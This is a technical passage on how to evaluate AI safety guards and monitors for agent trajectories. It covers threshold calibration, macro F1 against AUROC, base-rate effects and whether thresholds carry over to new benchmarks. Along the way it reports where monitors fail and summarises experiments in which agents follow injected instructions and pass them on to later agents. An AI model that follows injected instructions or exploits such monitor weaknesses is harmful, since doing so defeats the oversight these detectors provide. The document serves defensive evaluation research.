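The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts for the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, using whichever mode scored higher on each of the seven benchmarks. Averaging the team's published scores for either mode alone gives about 86. A rival guard, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, averages 87.0 without any such choice. Qwen3Guard's lead therefore depends on choosing between two thresholds after seeing the test results, which is more generous than Jiao and Anderson's treatment of it in their appendix.

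In the same report, doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made the model more permissive, and it changed some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. A guard's implicit threshold thus depends on the mix of examples in its training data, which may explain how the threshold comes to be badly placed. Qwen3Guard's training examples were chat prompts and responses.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a guard with an adjustable threshold, criticises Qwen3Guard for letting users choose only between strict and loose. Jiao and Anderson avoided this limit by reading the guard's probabilities directly.

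### What the probe had that the guards lacked

TACIT's probe had two advantages that the guards lacked. It was trained on the same six benchmarks that Jiao and Anderson tested it on, and its training weighted the two classes equally.

TACIT's two refined versions also had tuned thresholds. The ensemble averages several probes, and the multi-layer readout combines the most informative activations from many layers. Their mean macro F1 scores were 85.4 and 86.2 respectively on Qwen3-4B, and 85.1 and 85.4 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the plain probe scored 81.6. The two systems in the headline comparison, 86.2 against AgentDoG-4B's released score of 62.3, therefore differ in training data and threshold, as well as in whether they read activations or output a label.

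Another experiment in the paper makes it possible to estimate how much each of these contributes. Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-4B on the trajectories that TACIT had learned from, so that the model itself output "safe" or "unsafe". With that result in between, the 23.9 points break down as follows:

| Detector | Mean macro F1 (%) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B, released rule | 62.3 | |
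| AgentDoG-4B, threshold calibrated per benchmark | 65.5 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the six benchmarks | 84.2 | 18.7 |
| TACIT multi-layer readout of unmodified Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 2.0 |

These steps don't cleanly separate the causes of the lead, because AgentDoG-4B and the fine-tuned model also differ in their prompts and in the exact model they started from. But the middle step is so large that training on the benchmarks must explain most of the lead. An ordinary guard that outputs a word nearly matches TACIT's score when trained on the same data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the fine-tuned model scored 85.8, slightly above the multi-layer readout.

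The origin of the training data seems to matter more than the amount. Jiao and Anderson point out that TACIT had no advantage in amount, since each of its training runs used about 5,700 trajectories, while AgentDoG's developers generated more than 100,000 and kept about 52% of them. But each benchmark applies its own safety policy, and a detector trained on part of a benchmark can learn that policy. ATBench shows how large this advantage can be. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B reached 92.8 on it, while AgentDoG-4B reached only 65.9 after calibration, even though ATBench comes from the same generation process as AgentDoG's training data, although with different tools. When Jiao and Anderson kept the tested benchmark out of TACIT's training, TACIT's best readout led AgentDoG-4B by only 4.6 points.

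The last two points of improvement in the table could come from the activations or from the threshold. Jiao and Anderson also fitted TACIT to the activations of the fine-tuned model, which gave its own verdicts directly, without a tuned threshold. The plain probe, with its threshold at 0.5, scored 84.3, almost the same as those verdicts. The refined versions scored 86.4 and 86.5, but they had both more features and a tuned threshold. Choosing a threshold for the fine-tuned model on the same validation data would have shown how much of the difference comes from each.

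The comparison with calibrated guards favours the guards in one respect, because each guard had a separate threshold for every benchmark, while the probe used a single threshold throughout. The probe's 15.2-point lead over AgentDoG-4B is therefore conservative in that respect. The lead also varies by benchmark. On R-Judge, ASSEBench and AgentDojo, the best calibrated guard came within four points of the probe, and the margin of error for the probe alone is between three and five points. The probe leads clearly on TraceSafe (12.6 points over the best guard), OpenAgentSafety (19.7) and ATBench (27.6).

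### What a monitor with no information can gain

Calibration can raise a score a lot even if the detector has learned nothing. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) gives an example from 200 replayed AgentDojo cases, 160 with an injected instruction and 40 clean. The task was to tell attacked cases from clean ones, whether or not the agent obeyed, so the positive class is "attacked" rather than "unsafe", but the score is calculated the same way.

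Two of the detectors, which Sinha calls monitors, used simple rules. One searched the visible text for suspicious keywords, and the other checked the proposed tool against a list of unsafe ones. Both had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, which stayed the same when Sinha resampled the cases. This means each monitor gave every case the same score. The table shows their accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 and at the threshold needed to catch at least 90% of the attacked cases. The macro F1 scores are calculated from the counts.

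| Monitor | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at the 90%-recall threshold | Macro F1 at 0.5 | Macro F1 at the 90%-recall threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Tool list | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Hybrid | 0.999 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.97 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the two rule-based monitors flagged nothing, so they classified only the 40 clean cases correctly. To catch 90% of the attacks, they had to flag everything, which made them correct on only the 160 attacked cases. Their accuracy quadrupled and their macro F1 rose by 28 points, about as much as Qwen3Guard-4B gained on R-Judge, yet neither monitor could distinguish one case from another at any threshold. The size of a gain from calibration is therefore poor evidence that a guard's scores contain information. The macro F1 after calibration is better evidence, and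 here it is 0.44, below the 0.50 that random flagging can achieve.

The hybrid monitor, a weighted average of several others, has the opposite problem. It ranked the attacked cases almost perfectly above the clean ones, but none of its scores reached 0.5, so at that threshold it had the same accuracy as the two monitors with no information. Lowering the threshold to 0.453 left it with four misses and no false alarms. Its scores were probably low because some of its components gave every case a zero, which lowered the average without changing the order. Sinha considers a fixed 0.5 meaningful only for monitors that learned their scores from labelled data, and the activation probe in the same test had an accuracy of 0.995 at that threshold.

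These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of calibration, because Sinha set the 90%-recall thresholds on the same 200 cases. The replayed cases were also unusually easy to separate. In a harder test, Sinha let a language model choose its own next action in 280 cases. The model carried out the injected instruction in 141 cases, ignored it in 99, and faced no attack in 40. Sinha trained a probe to separate the 141 unsafe cases from the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, it flagged early all 141 unsafe cases, all 99 cases with ignored attacks, and 18 of the 40 cases without an attack, which gives a macro F1 of 0.49.

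The 18 false alarms on clean cases came from the threshold. The probe ranked all 99 ignored attacks above all 40 clean cases, so a higher threshold could have removed these false alarms. If that threshold still caught every unsafe case, macro F1 would have risen to 0.59. The other 99 false alarms came from the ranking, since the probe had mostly learned to recognise an attack rather than the model's response to it. Before the model acted, the probe's AUROC for telling obeyed attacks from ignored ones was 0.672. It rose to 0.763 when Sinha retrained the same kind of probe on attacked cases alone.

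## Whether a calibrated threshold carries over to new data

In the previous section, each guard's threshold was calibrated on the same benchmark that supplied its test trajectories. A company that installs a guard won't have this match, because its agents use different tools and their trajectories differ from those in any benchmark. The main objection to calibration is that a threshold tuned on one dataset may be wrong for another. Four experiments from 2026 test this by setting a threshold on one dataset and applying it unchanged to another. Two involve agents, and the other two involve images and chat prompts but use a threshold in the same way to turn scores into verdicts.

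### False-alarm limits on new data

The most controlled test comes from Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. They asked seven models that read both images and text to answer "U" for unsafe or "S" for safe, and used the probability of "U" as the score. For each model, they used 8,109 labelled images from the UnsafeBench benchmark to choose the threshold that caught the most unsafe images while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the safe ones. They then applied that threshold to 2,037 test images from UnsafeBench and 4,031 inputs from HoliSafe-Bench, each an image with a written question.

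The table shows the average over the seven models, in percent, for five ways of producing the score.

| Score | False positive rate, UnsafeBench | False positive rate, HoliSafe-Bench | Recall, UnsafeBench | Recall, HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 15 prompts | 6.0 | 17.4 | 29.7 | 40.7 |
| One prompt, chosen for the best probabilities | 5.4 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 28.9 |
| One prompt, chosen for recall at the 5% limit | 5.9 | 16.2 | 30.7 | 35.6 |
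| One prompt, with probability calibration | 5.1 | 19.5 | 28.3 | 44.8 |
| Average over 15 prompts, with probability calibration | 6.0 | 17.4 | 29.7 | 40.7 |

The thresholds gave false positive rates close to the 5% limit on new images from the same benchmark, but more than three times the limit on the other benchmark. A change in the share of unsafe inputs cannot explain this, because the false positive rate depends only on safe inputs.

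The false positive rate on HoliSafe-Bench varied far more between models than the averages suggest. It ranged from 2.6% to 27.0% with the average over 15 prompts, and from 0.4% to 52.1% with the prompt chosen for the best probabilities. Some thresholds had become too low and others too high, so adding a fixed safety margin would not have corrected them.

Recall also rose on HoliSafe-Bench, but only because the models flagged more of both the safe and the unsafe examples at the old threshold. Weng and colleagues used the HoliSafe-Bench labels to find each model's recall at a false positive rate of exactly 5%. For the average over 15 prompts, it was 21.2%, compared with 26.8% on UnsafeBench, so the models were worse at ranking unsafe examples above safe ones on HoliSafe-Bench.

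A threshold can also stop fitting when the prompt changes, even if the data stays the same. Across 15 rewordings of the same task, the standard deviation of a single input's score averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. An image could easily score 0.6 with one wording and 0.4 with another, so a team that edits its prompt should recalibrate the threshold.

Smaller changes in the data can also invalidate a threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a classifier that flags an email agent's reply if it closely resembles the emails the agent has retrieved. Such a reply may repeat an injected instruction and pass it on to the next agent. Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two language models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, and set a separate threshold for each model just above its fourth-highest score. This rule allows at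 most three false alerts, and in practice there were none.

For the test, Xiao collected another 192 legitimate replies from each model. The tasks were again acknowledging a message, quoting an email, paraphrasing one and reusing one as a template, but the requests were worded differently and the retrieved emails had a new format. DonkeyRail now wrongly flagged 15 of Luna's replies and 69 of Sol's. Because both the wording and the format changed, the experiment cannot show which mattered. In an earlier run, where the calibration and test replies shared request templates, DonkeyRail wrongly flagged none of the test replies.

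The calibrated thresholds also missed nearly every real case. Nineteen of Luna's replies to emails with injected instructions led two later agents to follow those instructions. DonkeyRail flagged 11 of these replies at a threshold of 0.5, but only one at the calibrated threshold. However, at 0.5 it also wrongly flagged 70 of Luna's legitimate replies and 98 of Sol's.

This trade would barely change macro F1. Combining Luna's 19 harmful replies and 192 legitimate test replies into one test set would give a macro F1 of 0.49 at either threshold, compared with 0.48 for never flagging anything. DonkeyRail's AUROC on these replies was only 0.64, so no threshold could have made it a good detector, and the result is weaker evidence about detectors that rank replies well.

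### What probability calibration can and cannot repair

The first and last rows of the table from Weng and colleagues are identical because probability calibration changed the scores but none of the verdicts, which they confirmed in 127,428 comparisons. The calibration functions they fitted to the averaged scores always turn a higher score into a higher probability, so the inputs stay in the same order and a threshold set to the same 5% limit flags the same inputs. Probability calibration of this kind can change verdicts only if the threshold stays at a fixed number, such as 0.5.

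Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ROUTESCAN*, use it in that way. Their detector looks for harmful prompts sent to mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token to a few of many small subnetworks. It never reads the prompt. It measures how the work is spread over the subnetworks on the graphics processor and computes a raw score s. Lv and colleagues then fit

p = σ(as + b)

on labelled validation data from the source datasets, and flag a prompt if p is at least 0.5. With a positive a, this happens exactly when s is at least −b/a. The threshold of 0.5 looks fixed, but it is really a threshold on the raw score that they tuned on the source data.

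This threshold carried over fairly well. Lv and colleagues tested four models on two types of GPU, holding out each of four datasets of harmful prompts in turn. On the held-out datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.919 to 0.999 and the F1 of the harmful class from 0.847 to 0.985. However, the conditions were favourable because the researchers made a benign version of each harmful prompt by replacing its harmful words, so the source and target data had similar structures and similar shares of harmful prompts.

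In a second test, Lv and colleagues changed the type of jailbreak, which is a prompt rewritten to get past a model's safety training. In one case AUROC was 0.954 but F1 was only 0.848. They suggest that the threshold adapted badly to the new data, but this probably explains only a small part of the error. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.954 limits accuracy on balanced data to about 88%, and the measured accuracy was 85%. The threshold would then account for three or four percentage points of error, and imperfect ranking for about twelve.

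The same detector gives a clearer example on the type of jailbreak in its training data, where its AUROC rounded to 1.0000 but its accuracy was 92%. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, the reported accuracy and F1 imply that it caught every jailbreak and wrongly flagged about 16% of the benign prompts. A higher threshold would have removed almost all of these errors. The source data also contained plain harmful requests, which probably score closer to benign prompts than jailbreaks do, and this may have pulled the threshold down.

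Another approach is to train a guard so that its confidence stays reliable when the input changes. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including a conversation and an agent trace. They fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, on these versions. Training penalized any gap between the guard's confidence on one version and the probability it gave to the correct label on other versions of the same case. The penalty weighted overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence.

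Pham and colleagues then tested a threshold for deciding when to trust the guard. If the guard's confidence in its safe or unsafe label reached the threshold, the label stood. Otherwise, the case would go to a person or a stronger model. They tuned the threshold on held-back cases so that the guard would decide at least 80% of them, separately for a guard trained with the penalty and one trained without it. They then applied each guard, with its own threshold, to three new benchmarks: ATBench, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench. The last two test whether a guard can tell if an agent's run or a conversation breaks a written policy.

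| | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided, without the penalty (%) | 34.11 | 41.92 | 40.67 |
| Cases decided, with the penalty (%) | 73.26 | 78.35 | 75.92 |
| Unsafe-class F1 on those cases, without the penalty | 87.54 | 79.87 | 85.43 |
| Unsafe-class F1 on those cases, with the penalty | 74.95 | 67.20 | 82.26 |

Without the penalty, the guard decided about half as many cases as the researchers had aimed for. When neither guard could defer, their F1 scores differed by at most about two points on every benchmark, so the guards differed mainly in confidence.

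Deferring more often on unfamiliar input can be reasonable. The guard without the penalty was more accurate on the cases it decided, although those were the easier ones. But a company that had hired enough reviewers for a fifth of its trajectories would have had to review two thirds of them. A guard can also have reliable confidence and still be inaccurate. Even with the penalty, the guard's unsafe-class F1 on all of ATBench was 66.4, about the same as flagging every trajectory would give.

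Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, helped less than the training penalty. It divides a model's logits by a single number, which Pham and colleagues fitted on their own validation data. They measured the result with expected calibration error (ECE), which groups cases by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Over the three new benchmarks, the average ECE was 30.0 points without correction, 18.5 with temperature scaling and 7.9 with the training penalty.

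### Strong ranking with poor probabilities

Guards that rank well can still have unreliable probabilities. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guards on six datasets of chat prompts and responses. They measured ranking with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve over all thresholds, and verdicts with F1 at a threshold of 0.5. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best average AUPRC, at 94.1 compared with 92.7 for their own LLaDA-Guard, but LLaDA-Guard had the higher F1, at 84.9 compared with 82.8. LLaDA-Guard also had a lower expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.0875 compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard.

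Unlike most guards, LLaDA-Guard scores a text by hiding parts of it and measuring how well it can reconstruct them when the text is labelled safe and when it is labelled unsafe. It chooses the label that gives the better reconstruction. Lek and colleagues think other guards become overconfident because they learn to predict a single word and can rely on a few suspicious phrases.

The smallest ShieldGemma, with two billion parameters, shows that a model can rank responses well but classify them poorly at a fixed threshold. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of chat responses, its AUPRC was 90.9, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 26.2. Its flags were mostly correct, so an F1 that low means it missed roughly 85% of the unsafe responses. AUPRC is harder to interpret than AUROC because random guessing already gives a score equal to the base rate, but the nine-billion-parameter version had a slightly lower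 AUPRC on the same dataset, 88.4, and a much higher F1, 62.7.

### When a whole benchmark is missing from training

To test transfer on agent trajectories, Jiao and Anderson trained their probe on five of their six benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, with each benchmark held out in turn. The macro F1 scores below are for the plain probe on Qwen3-4B, in percent.

| Benchmark | In the training data | Held out of training | Drop |
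|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.0 | 85.4 | 9.6 |
| TraceSafe | 77.5 | 41.7 | 35.8 |
| ATBench | 93.5 | 59.8 | 33.7 |
| ASSEBench | 85.2 | 73.5 | 11.7 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 67.9 | 56.2 | 11.7 |
| AgentDojo | 65.1 | 58.8 | 6.3 |
| Mean | 80.7 | 62.6 | 18.1 |

The two columns don't use exactly the same test trajectories, but this explains little of the drop, because the guards' average scores barely changed between the two sets. The probe's lead over AgentDoG-4B under its released rule shrank from 18.4 points to 1.5.

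This probe keeps its threshold at 0.5, but training determines what a score of 0.5 means. If trajectories from a new benchmark all receive lower scores, 0.5 becomes too high for them even if the probe still ranks them well. The probe may also have learned each benchmark's rules for what counts as unsafe, in which case it would rank trajectories from a new benchmark poorly. Macro F1 falls in both cases.

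The score of 41.7 on TraceSafe is consistent with two completely different detectors. About 48% of the trajectories in this benchmark are unsafe.

| | Perfect ranking, threshold too high | No ability to rank |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe trajectories flagged | 7% | 11% |
| Safe trajectories flagged | 0% | 11% |
| Macro F1 | about 42 | about 42 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Macro F1 with the best threshold | 100 | about 50 |

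Choosing a new threshold using a few labelled trajectories would fix the first detector completely, while the second would need retraining. AUROC helps distinguish the two cases because it depends only on the order of the scores. If AUROC is as high on the new benchmark as on the old one but macro F1 has dropped, the threshold is the most likely cause, provided the base rate is similar. If AUROC has dropped too, the ranking is at least partly responsible. Tuning the threshold on part of the new benchmark and measuring macro F1 on the rest helps estimate how much. The gain over the old threshold is the macro F1 lost by not retuning, and the remaining errors come mostly from the ranking.

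It is best to compute AUROC for each benchmark separately and then for all of them together, because a gap between the separate and combined figures is a sign that a threshold from one benchmark may not suit another. Suppose a detector gives safe trajectories 0.6 and unsafe ones 0.7 on one benchmark, but 0.2 and 0.3 on another of the same size and base rate. Its AUROC is 1.0 on each benchmark and 0.75 on the two combined. A threshold of 0.5 would flag everything in the first benchmark and nothing in the second, and no single threshold would classify both correctly.

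Jiao and Anderson's ensemble of probes, one of their refined detectors with tuned thresholds, scored 4.7 points higher than the plain probe on familiar benchmarks but only 0.7 points higher on held-out benchmarks. On AgentDojo it scored 6.7 points lower. This is only weak evidence that the tuned threshold did not carry over, because the extra probes could also have caused these results if they had fitted details of the training benchmarks.

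### A threshold of 0.5 is also a transferred threshold

These results give good reason to distrust a threshold tuned on other data, and just as much reason to distrust an untuned 0.5. A guard's training data determines which inputs score above 0.5, so anyone who applies 0.5 to new trajectories is also using a threshold that depends on other data, usually without knowing much about that data.

A guard's released decision rule can fail badly in a new setting. Pham and colleagues tested PolicyGuard-4B, which was built to find policy violations in agent trajectories. Its unsafe-class F1 was 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench, which tests this task, and 7.1 on ATBench. F1 does not show whether the ranking or the threshold failed on ATBench. But calibrating on the target benchmark raised the average score of all three guards in the previous section, so their released thresholds were part of the problem.

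Lek and colleagues defend 0.5 by arguing that choosing the best threshold requires knowing the share of unsafe cases in use, which is often unknown. This is a fair reason to use 0.5 as a common convention when comparing guards, but it doesn't make 0.5 a good threshold for those guards. A threshold tuned on several varied benchmarks might well do better on a new one than the released rule. Researchers could test this directly by tuning each guard's threshold on five of Jiao and Anderson's benchmarks and comparing it with the released rule on the sixth.

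Until there is such evidence, anyone who uses a threshold has to check it on their own data, wherever the threshold came from. Checking the false positive rate takes only safe trajectories, and not many. Out of 100 safe trajectories, a detector that keeps to a 5% limit would wrongly flag about 5, while one with the average rate Weng and colleagues found on their second benchmark would flag about 17. Checking recall is harder because it takes labelled unsafe trajectories, and a company may have seen only a few.

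## Comparing and averaging scores across benchmarks with different base rates

Macro F1 depends on the base rate, so it can change on new data even if a detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, notes that the number of cases, the base rate and the detector's accuracy on each class determine all four counts. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate p, the counts as shares of the test set are

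TP = pr, FN = p(1 − r), FP = (1 − p)f, TN = (1 − p)(1 − f).

Putting these into the definition of macro F1 gives

macro F1 = pr / [p(1 + r) + (1 − p)f] + (1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(2 − f) + p(1 − r)].

### One detector at four base rates

The table applies this formula to a detector that catches 80% of unsafe trajectories and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

| Base rate | Unsafe-class F1 | Safe-class F1 | Macro F1 | Macro F1 of always answering "safe" | Macro F1 with a new threshold |
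|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the detector scores lower than one that never flags anything, even though it still catches four in five unsafe trajectories. The two scores are equal at a base rate of about 0.34%.

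Macro F1 falls because the unsafe-class F1 falls. When only 0.1% of trajectories are unsafe, false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than 100 to one, and the unsafe-class F1 is close to zero. Macro F1 is then little more than half the safe-class F1, and recall hardly affects it. If the detector caught no unsafe trajectories but kept the same false positive rate, its macro F1 would drop only from 0.48 to 0.47.

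Macro F1 also falls when unsafe trajectories are the majority. The same detector scores 0.80 at a base rate of 75% and 0.68 at 90%, while its unsafe-class F1 keeps rising with the base rate.

Macro F1 falls at low base rates partly because the threshold is fixed. The last column shows macro F1 with the best threshold for each base rate, assuming that the scores of the two classes follow normal distributions with equal variance. At a 1% base rate, the new threshold would cut the false positive rate to about 0.6% and recall to about 35%, raising macro F1 from 0.54 to 0.68. A threshold calibrated on a balanced benchmark is therefore too low for macro F1 where unsafe trajectories are rare, even if the score distribution within each class stays the same.

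Li simulated how the base rate affects 18 measures, using real data on whether people reoffended after an arrest. The simulation covered 156 scenarios, five common machine learning models and a random guesser, and kept the sample size and the relationships between variables constant. Measures that depended less on the base rate gave more consistent scores and more consistent rankings of the models. AUROC varied least on both. The 18 measures included ordinary F1 but not macro F1. Consistency alone is weak evidence that a measure is good, since a measure that gave every model the same score would be perfectly consistent.

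### What the benchmarks contain

A benchmark's base rate mostly reflects how the benchmark was built. TraceSafe has 90 unsafe records for each of its twelve types of attack. The AgentDojo trajectories come from two small models that Jiao and Anderson ran as agents, with and without an attack, so their base rate depends on how often those models obeyed the injected instruction. For HINTBench, Wang and colleagues selected 400 unsafe and 136 safe trajectories from the 685 that three annotators had unanimously accepted, out of 1,147 candidates. None of these base rates is an estimate of how often agents do harm in practice.

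The next table gives the scores of the two constant verdicts at each benchmark's base rate, along with Qwen3Guard's score under its released decision rule. All values are percentages.

| Benchmark | Unsafe | Always safe, macro F1 | Always unsafe, macro F1 | Always unsafe, unsafe-class F1 | Qwen3Guard, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 17.8 | 45.1 | 15.1 | 30.2 | 45.9 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 41.1 | 37.1 | 29.1 | 58.3 | 39.5 |
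| TraceSafe | 48.0 | 34.2 | 32.4 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| ATBench | 49.7 | 33.5 | 33.2 | 66.4 | 36.3 |
| R-Judge | 52.7 | 32.1 | 34.5 | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| ASSEBench | 53.0 | 32.0 | 34.6 | 69.3 | 45.1 |
| HINTBench | 74.6 | 20.2 | 42.7 | 85.5 | 21.6 |

The first six Qwen3Guard scores are for the four-billion-parameter version, which Jiao and Anderson ran on every trajectory in each benchmark. The HINTBench score is for the eight-billion-parameter version, which Wang and colleagues tested.

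Qwen3Guard scores highest on AgentDojo, but that score is less than one point above the baseline of always answering "safe". On ASSEBench it scores slightly lower, but 13 points above the same baseline. This difference isn't visible from the guard's two scores alone, which are nearly equal. Its scores on AgentDojo and HINTBench differ by 24.3 points, and the baseline's scores differ by nearly the same amount, 24.9 points.

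The base rate matters much less for a detector that works well on both classes. The detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate would score 0.82 at AgentDojo's base rate, 0.85 at ATBench's and 0.80 at HINTBench's. Across these benchmarks, differences in base rate could change a good detector's macro F1 by about five points and a nearly constant detector's by about 25.

The base rate can also differ between studies that use the same benchmark. Jiao and Anderson used 1,298 OpenAgentSafety trajectories, of which 41.1% were unsafe, while Jiang and colleagues used 289, of which 65.4% were unsafe. Flagging every trajectory as unsafe gives an unsafe-class F1 of 58 on the larger set and 79 on the smaller one, so a guard that scores 70 would beat this baseline only on the larger set. For HINTBench, Jiang and colleagues list 583 unsafe and 126 safe trajectories, or 82.2% unsafe.

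### Resampling HINTBench to equal classes

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the base rate by changing it within one benchmark. They kept all 136 safe trajectories, drew 136 of the 400 unsafe ones at random, and scored the detectors on this balanced set. They repeated the draw with five seeds and averaged the results. The table shows nine of the 19 detectors, with all scores in percent.

| Detector | Macro F1, 75% unsafe | Macro F1, 50% unsafe | Safe / unsafe F1, 75% unsafe | Safe / unsafe F1, 50% unsafe |
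|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 82.1 | 71.3 / 89.4 | 81.0 / 83.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 72.1 / 88.2 | 84.1 / 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 / 87.0 | 74.9 / 79.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.2 | 81.6 | 66.1 / 82.2 | 83.1 / 80.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.8 | 62.4 | 50.1 / 49.5 | 74.8 / 50.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 53.2 | 50.1 | 28.1 / 78.3 | 35.9 / 64.3 |
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B | 48.3 | 40.0 | 12.3 / 84.3 | 13.3 / 66.7 |
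| LlamaGuard3-8B | 29.3 | 41.5 | 40.1 / 18.5 | 65.0 / 17.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 21.6 | 35.1 | 40.8 / 2.5 | 67.0 / 3.2 |

Wang and colleagues describe the rankings as largely consistent. That is fair for the 13 general-purpose models, none of which moved more than two places, although Kimi-K2.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the top. Some pairs of models switched order. DeepSeek-R1 was 1.5 points ahead of MiniMax-M2.5 on the original set and 4.5 points behind it on the balanced one. DeepSeek-R1 correctly classified 86% of unsafe trajectories and 68% of safe ones, compared with 72% and 90% for MiniMax-M2.5. By the formula above, they would tie at a base rate of about 69%.

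The ranking of general models relative to guards changed more. On the original set, Qwen3-14B scored 44.4, behind ShieldAgent and both versions of AgentDoG. On the balanced set, it scored 55.2, ahead of all six guards.

For the strongest models, balancing the classes nearly closed the gap between safe-class and unsafe-class F1. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap fell from 18 points to 2. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that a bias towards "unsafe" was not the main reason for these models' high scores. But Qwen3-32B's gap grew from less than one point to 25. It caught only 33% of unsafe trajectories and correctly classified 99% of safe ones. Its two F1 scores had been nearly equal on the original set only because unsafe trajectories were so common there.

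ShieldAgent and the two AgentDoG versions, which label most trajectories unsafe, lost between 3 and 8 points of macro F1. LlamaGuard3-8B, Qwen3Guard-8B and ShieldGemma-9B, which label most of them safe, gained between 12 and 14. A guard that always answered "safe" would have gained 13 points, from 20.2 to 33.3, so the gains don't reflect better detection.

The formula gives nearly the same results without resampling. Wang and colleagues list the recall on each class for twelve of the general models. Entering those figures into the formula with a base rate of 50% reproduces every balanced score to within two points. The formula also uses all 400 unsafe trajectories, whereas each random draw leaves out 264. Repeating the draw cannot make the false positive rate more precise, because every balanced set contains the same 136 safe trajectories.

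### A harder dataset with a higher score

A higher F1 on one dataset than on another doesn't always mean that the first is easier. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) constructed a counterexample in *Anomaly Detection*. Researchers in their field call the base rate of anomalies the contamination rate. They drew normal points from a bell-shaped cloud and placed anomalies on a noisy ring around its centre. A ring of radius 2.5 made an easy dataset, and a ring of radius 2.1 made a harder one because more anomalies lay among the normal points.

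Fourure and colleagues tested a simple model on an easy dataset and a hard one. Its F1 was higher on the easy dataset when both had the same contamination rate (the share of anomalies), but higher on the hard dataset when that dataset had the higher rate. They used the F1 of the anomaly class, which rises with the base rate, but the same reversal can occur with macro F1. The detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.76 on a benchmark where 10% of trajectories are unsafe. If its recall fell to 75% and its false positive rate rose to 20% on a harder benchmark with a base rate of 50%, it would score 0.77.

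They also ran one kind of model on three standard datasets under three test procedures. The first put 20% of the data in the test set and discarded any anomalies left in the training data. The second moved those anomalies into the test set. The third did the same but reduced the test share to 5%, which removed most of the normal points from the test set while keeping all the anomalies.

| Dataset | F1, first procedure | F1, second procedure | F1, third procedure | AUROC, second procedure |
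|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Kddcup | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Thyroid | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Kddcup is the hardest dataset by F1 under the first procedure and the easiest under the other two. By AUROC, it is the hardest under all three, and its score hardly changes. The dataset's size and original contamination rate imply that anomalies made up about 20% of the Kddcup test set under the first procedure, 55% under the second and 83% under the third. At 83%, flagging everything as anomalous gives an F1 of 0.91, so the 0.94 is only a small improvement.

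These results are harder to interpret than the toy example because Fourure and colleagues also switched from setting the threshold on the training data in the first procedure to setting it on the test data in the second. Kddcup rose from last to first between those two procedures. The second and third procedures both set the threshold by flagging as many points as there were anomalies, and F1 still rose on all three datasets from the second to the third.

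Fourure and colleagues recommend AUROC instead. AUROC works for comparing how hard datasets are, but it would not reveal a badly placed threshold in a guard that users install with its released decision rule.

### What an average over benchmarks measures

Jiang and colleagues give their six benchmarks equal weight so that a large benchmark such as AgentHazard does not dominate a small one such as OpenAgentSafety. Jiao and Anderson also weight their six benchmarks equally.

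An equal-weight mean is the expected score on a benchmark picked at random from the six, not the detector's score on any actual collection of trajectories. Adding up the counts from all the benchmarks before computing F1 gives the score on the combined collection, and the evaluation software of Jiang and colleagues also records this pooled version. However, AgentHazard supplies almost half of the unsafe trajectories in the pool. The floor also depends on the method, since flagging everything gives an unsafe-class F1 of 79.8 when averaged and 84.9 when pooled.

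If one detector has higher recall and a lower false positive rate than another on every benchmark, neither method can rank it lower by average macro F1, provided each method uses the same trajectories and benchmark weights for both detectors. The order can depend on the choice of benchmarks when one detector has higher recall but also a higher false positive rate, or when each detector does better on different benchmarks.

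A single benchmark, such as AgentHazard, can affect how systems rank. All of AgentHazard's trajectories are unsafe, so flagging more of them can only raise a system's unsafe-class F1. The table gives the average unsafe-class F1 of five systems with and without AgentHazard.

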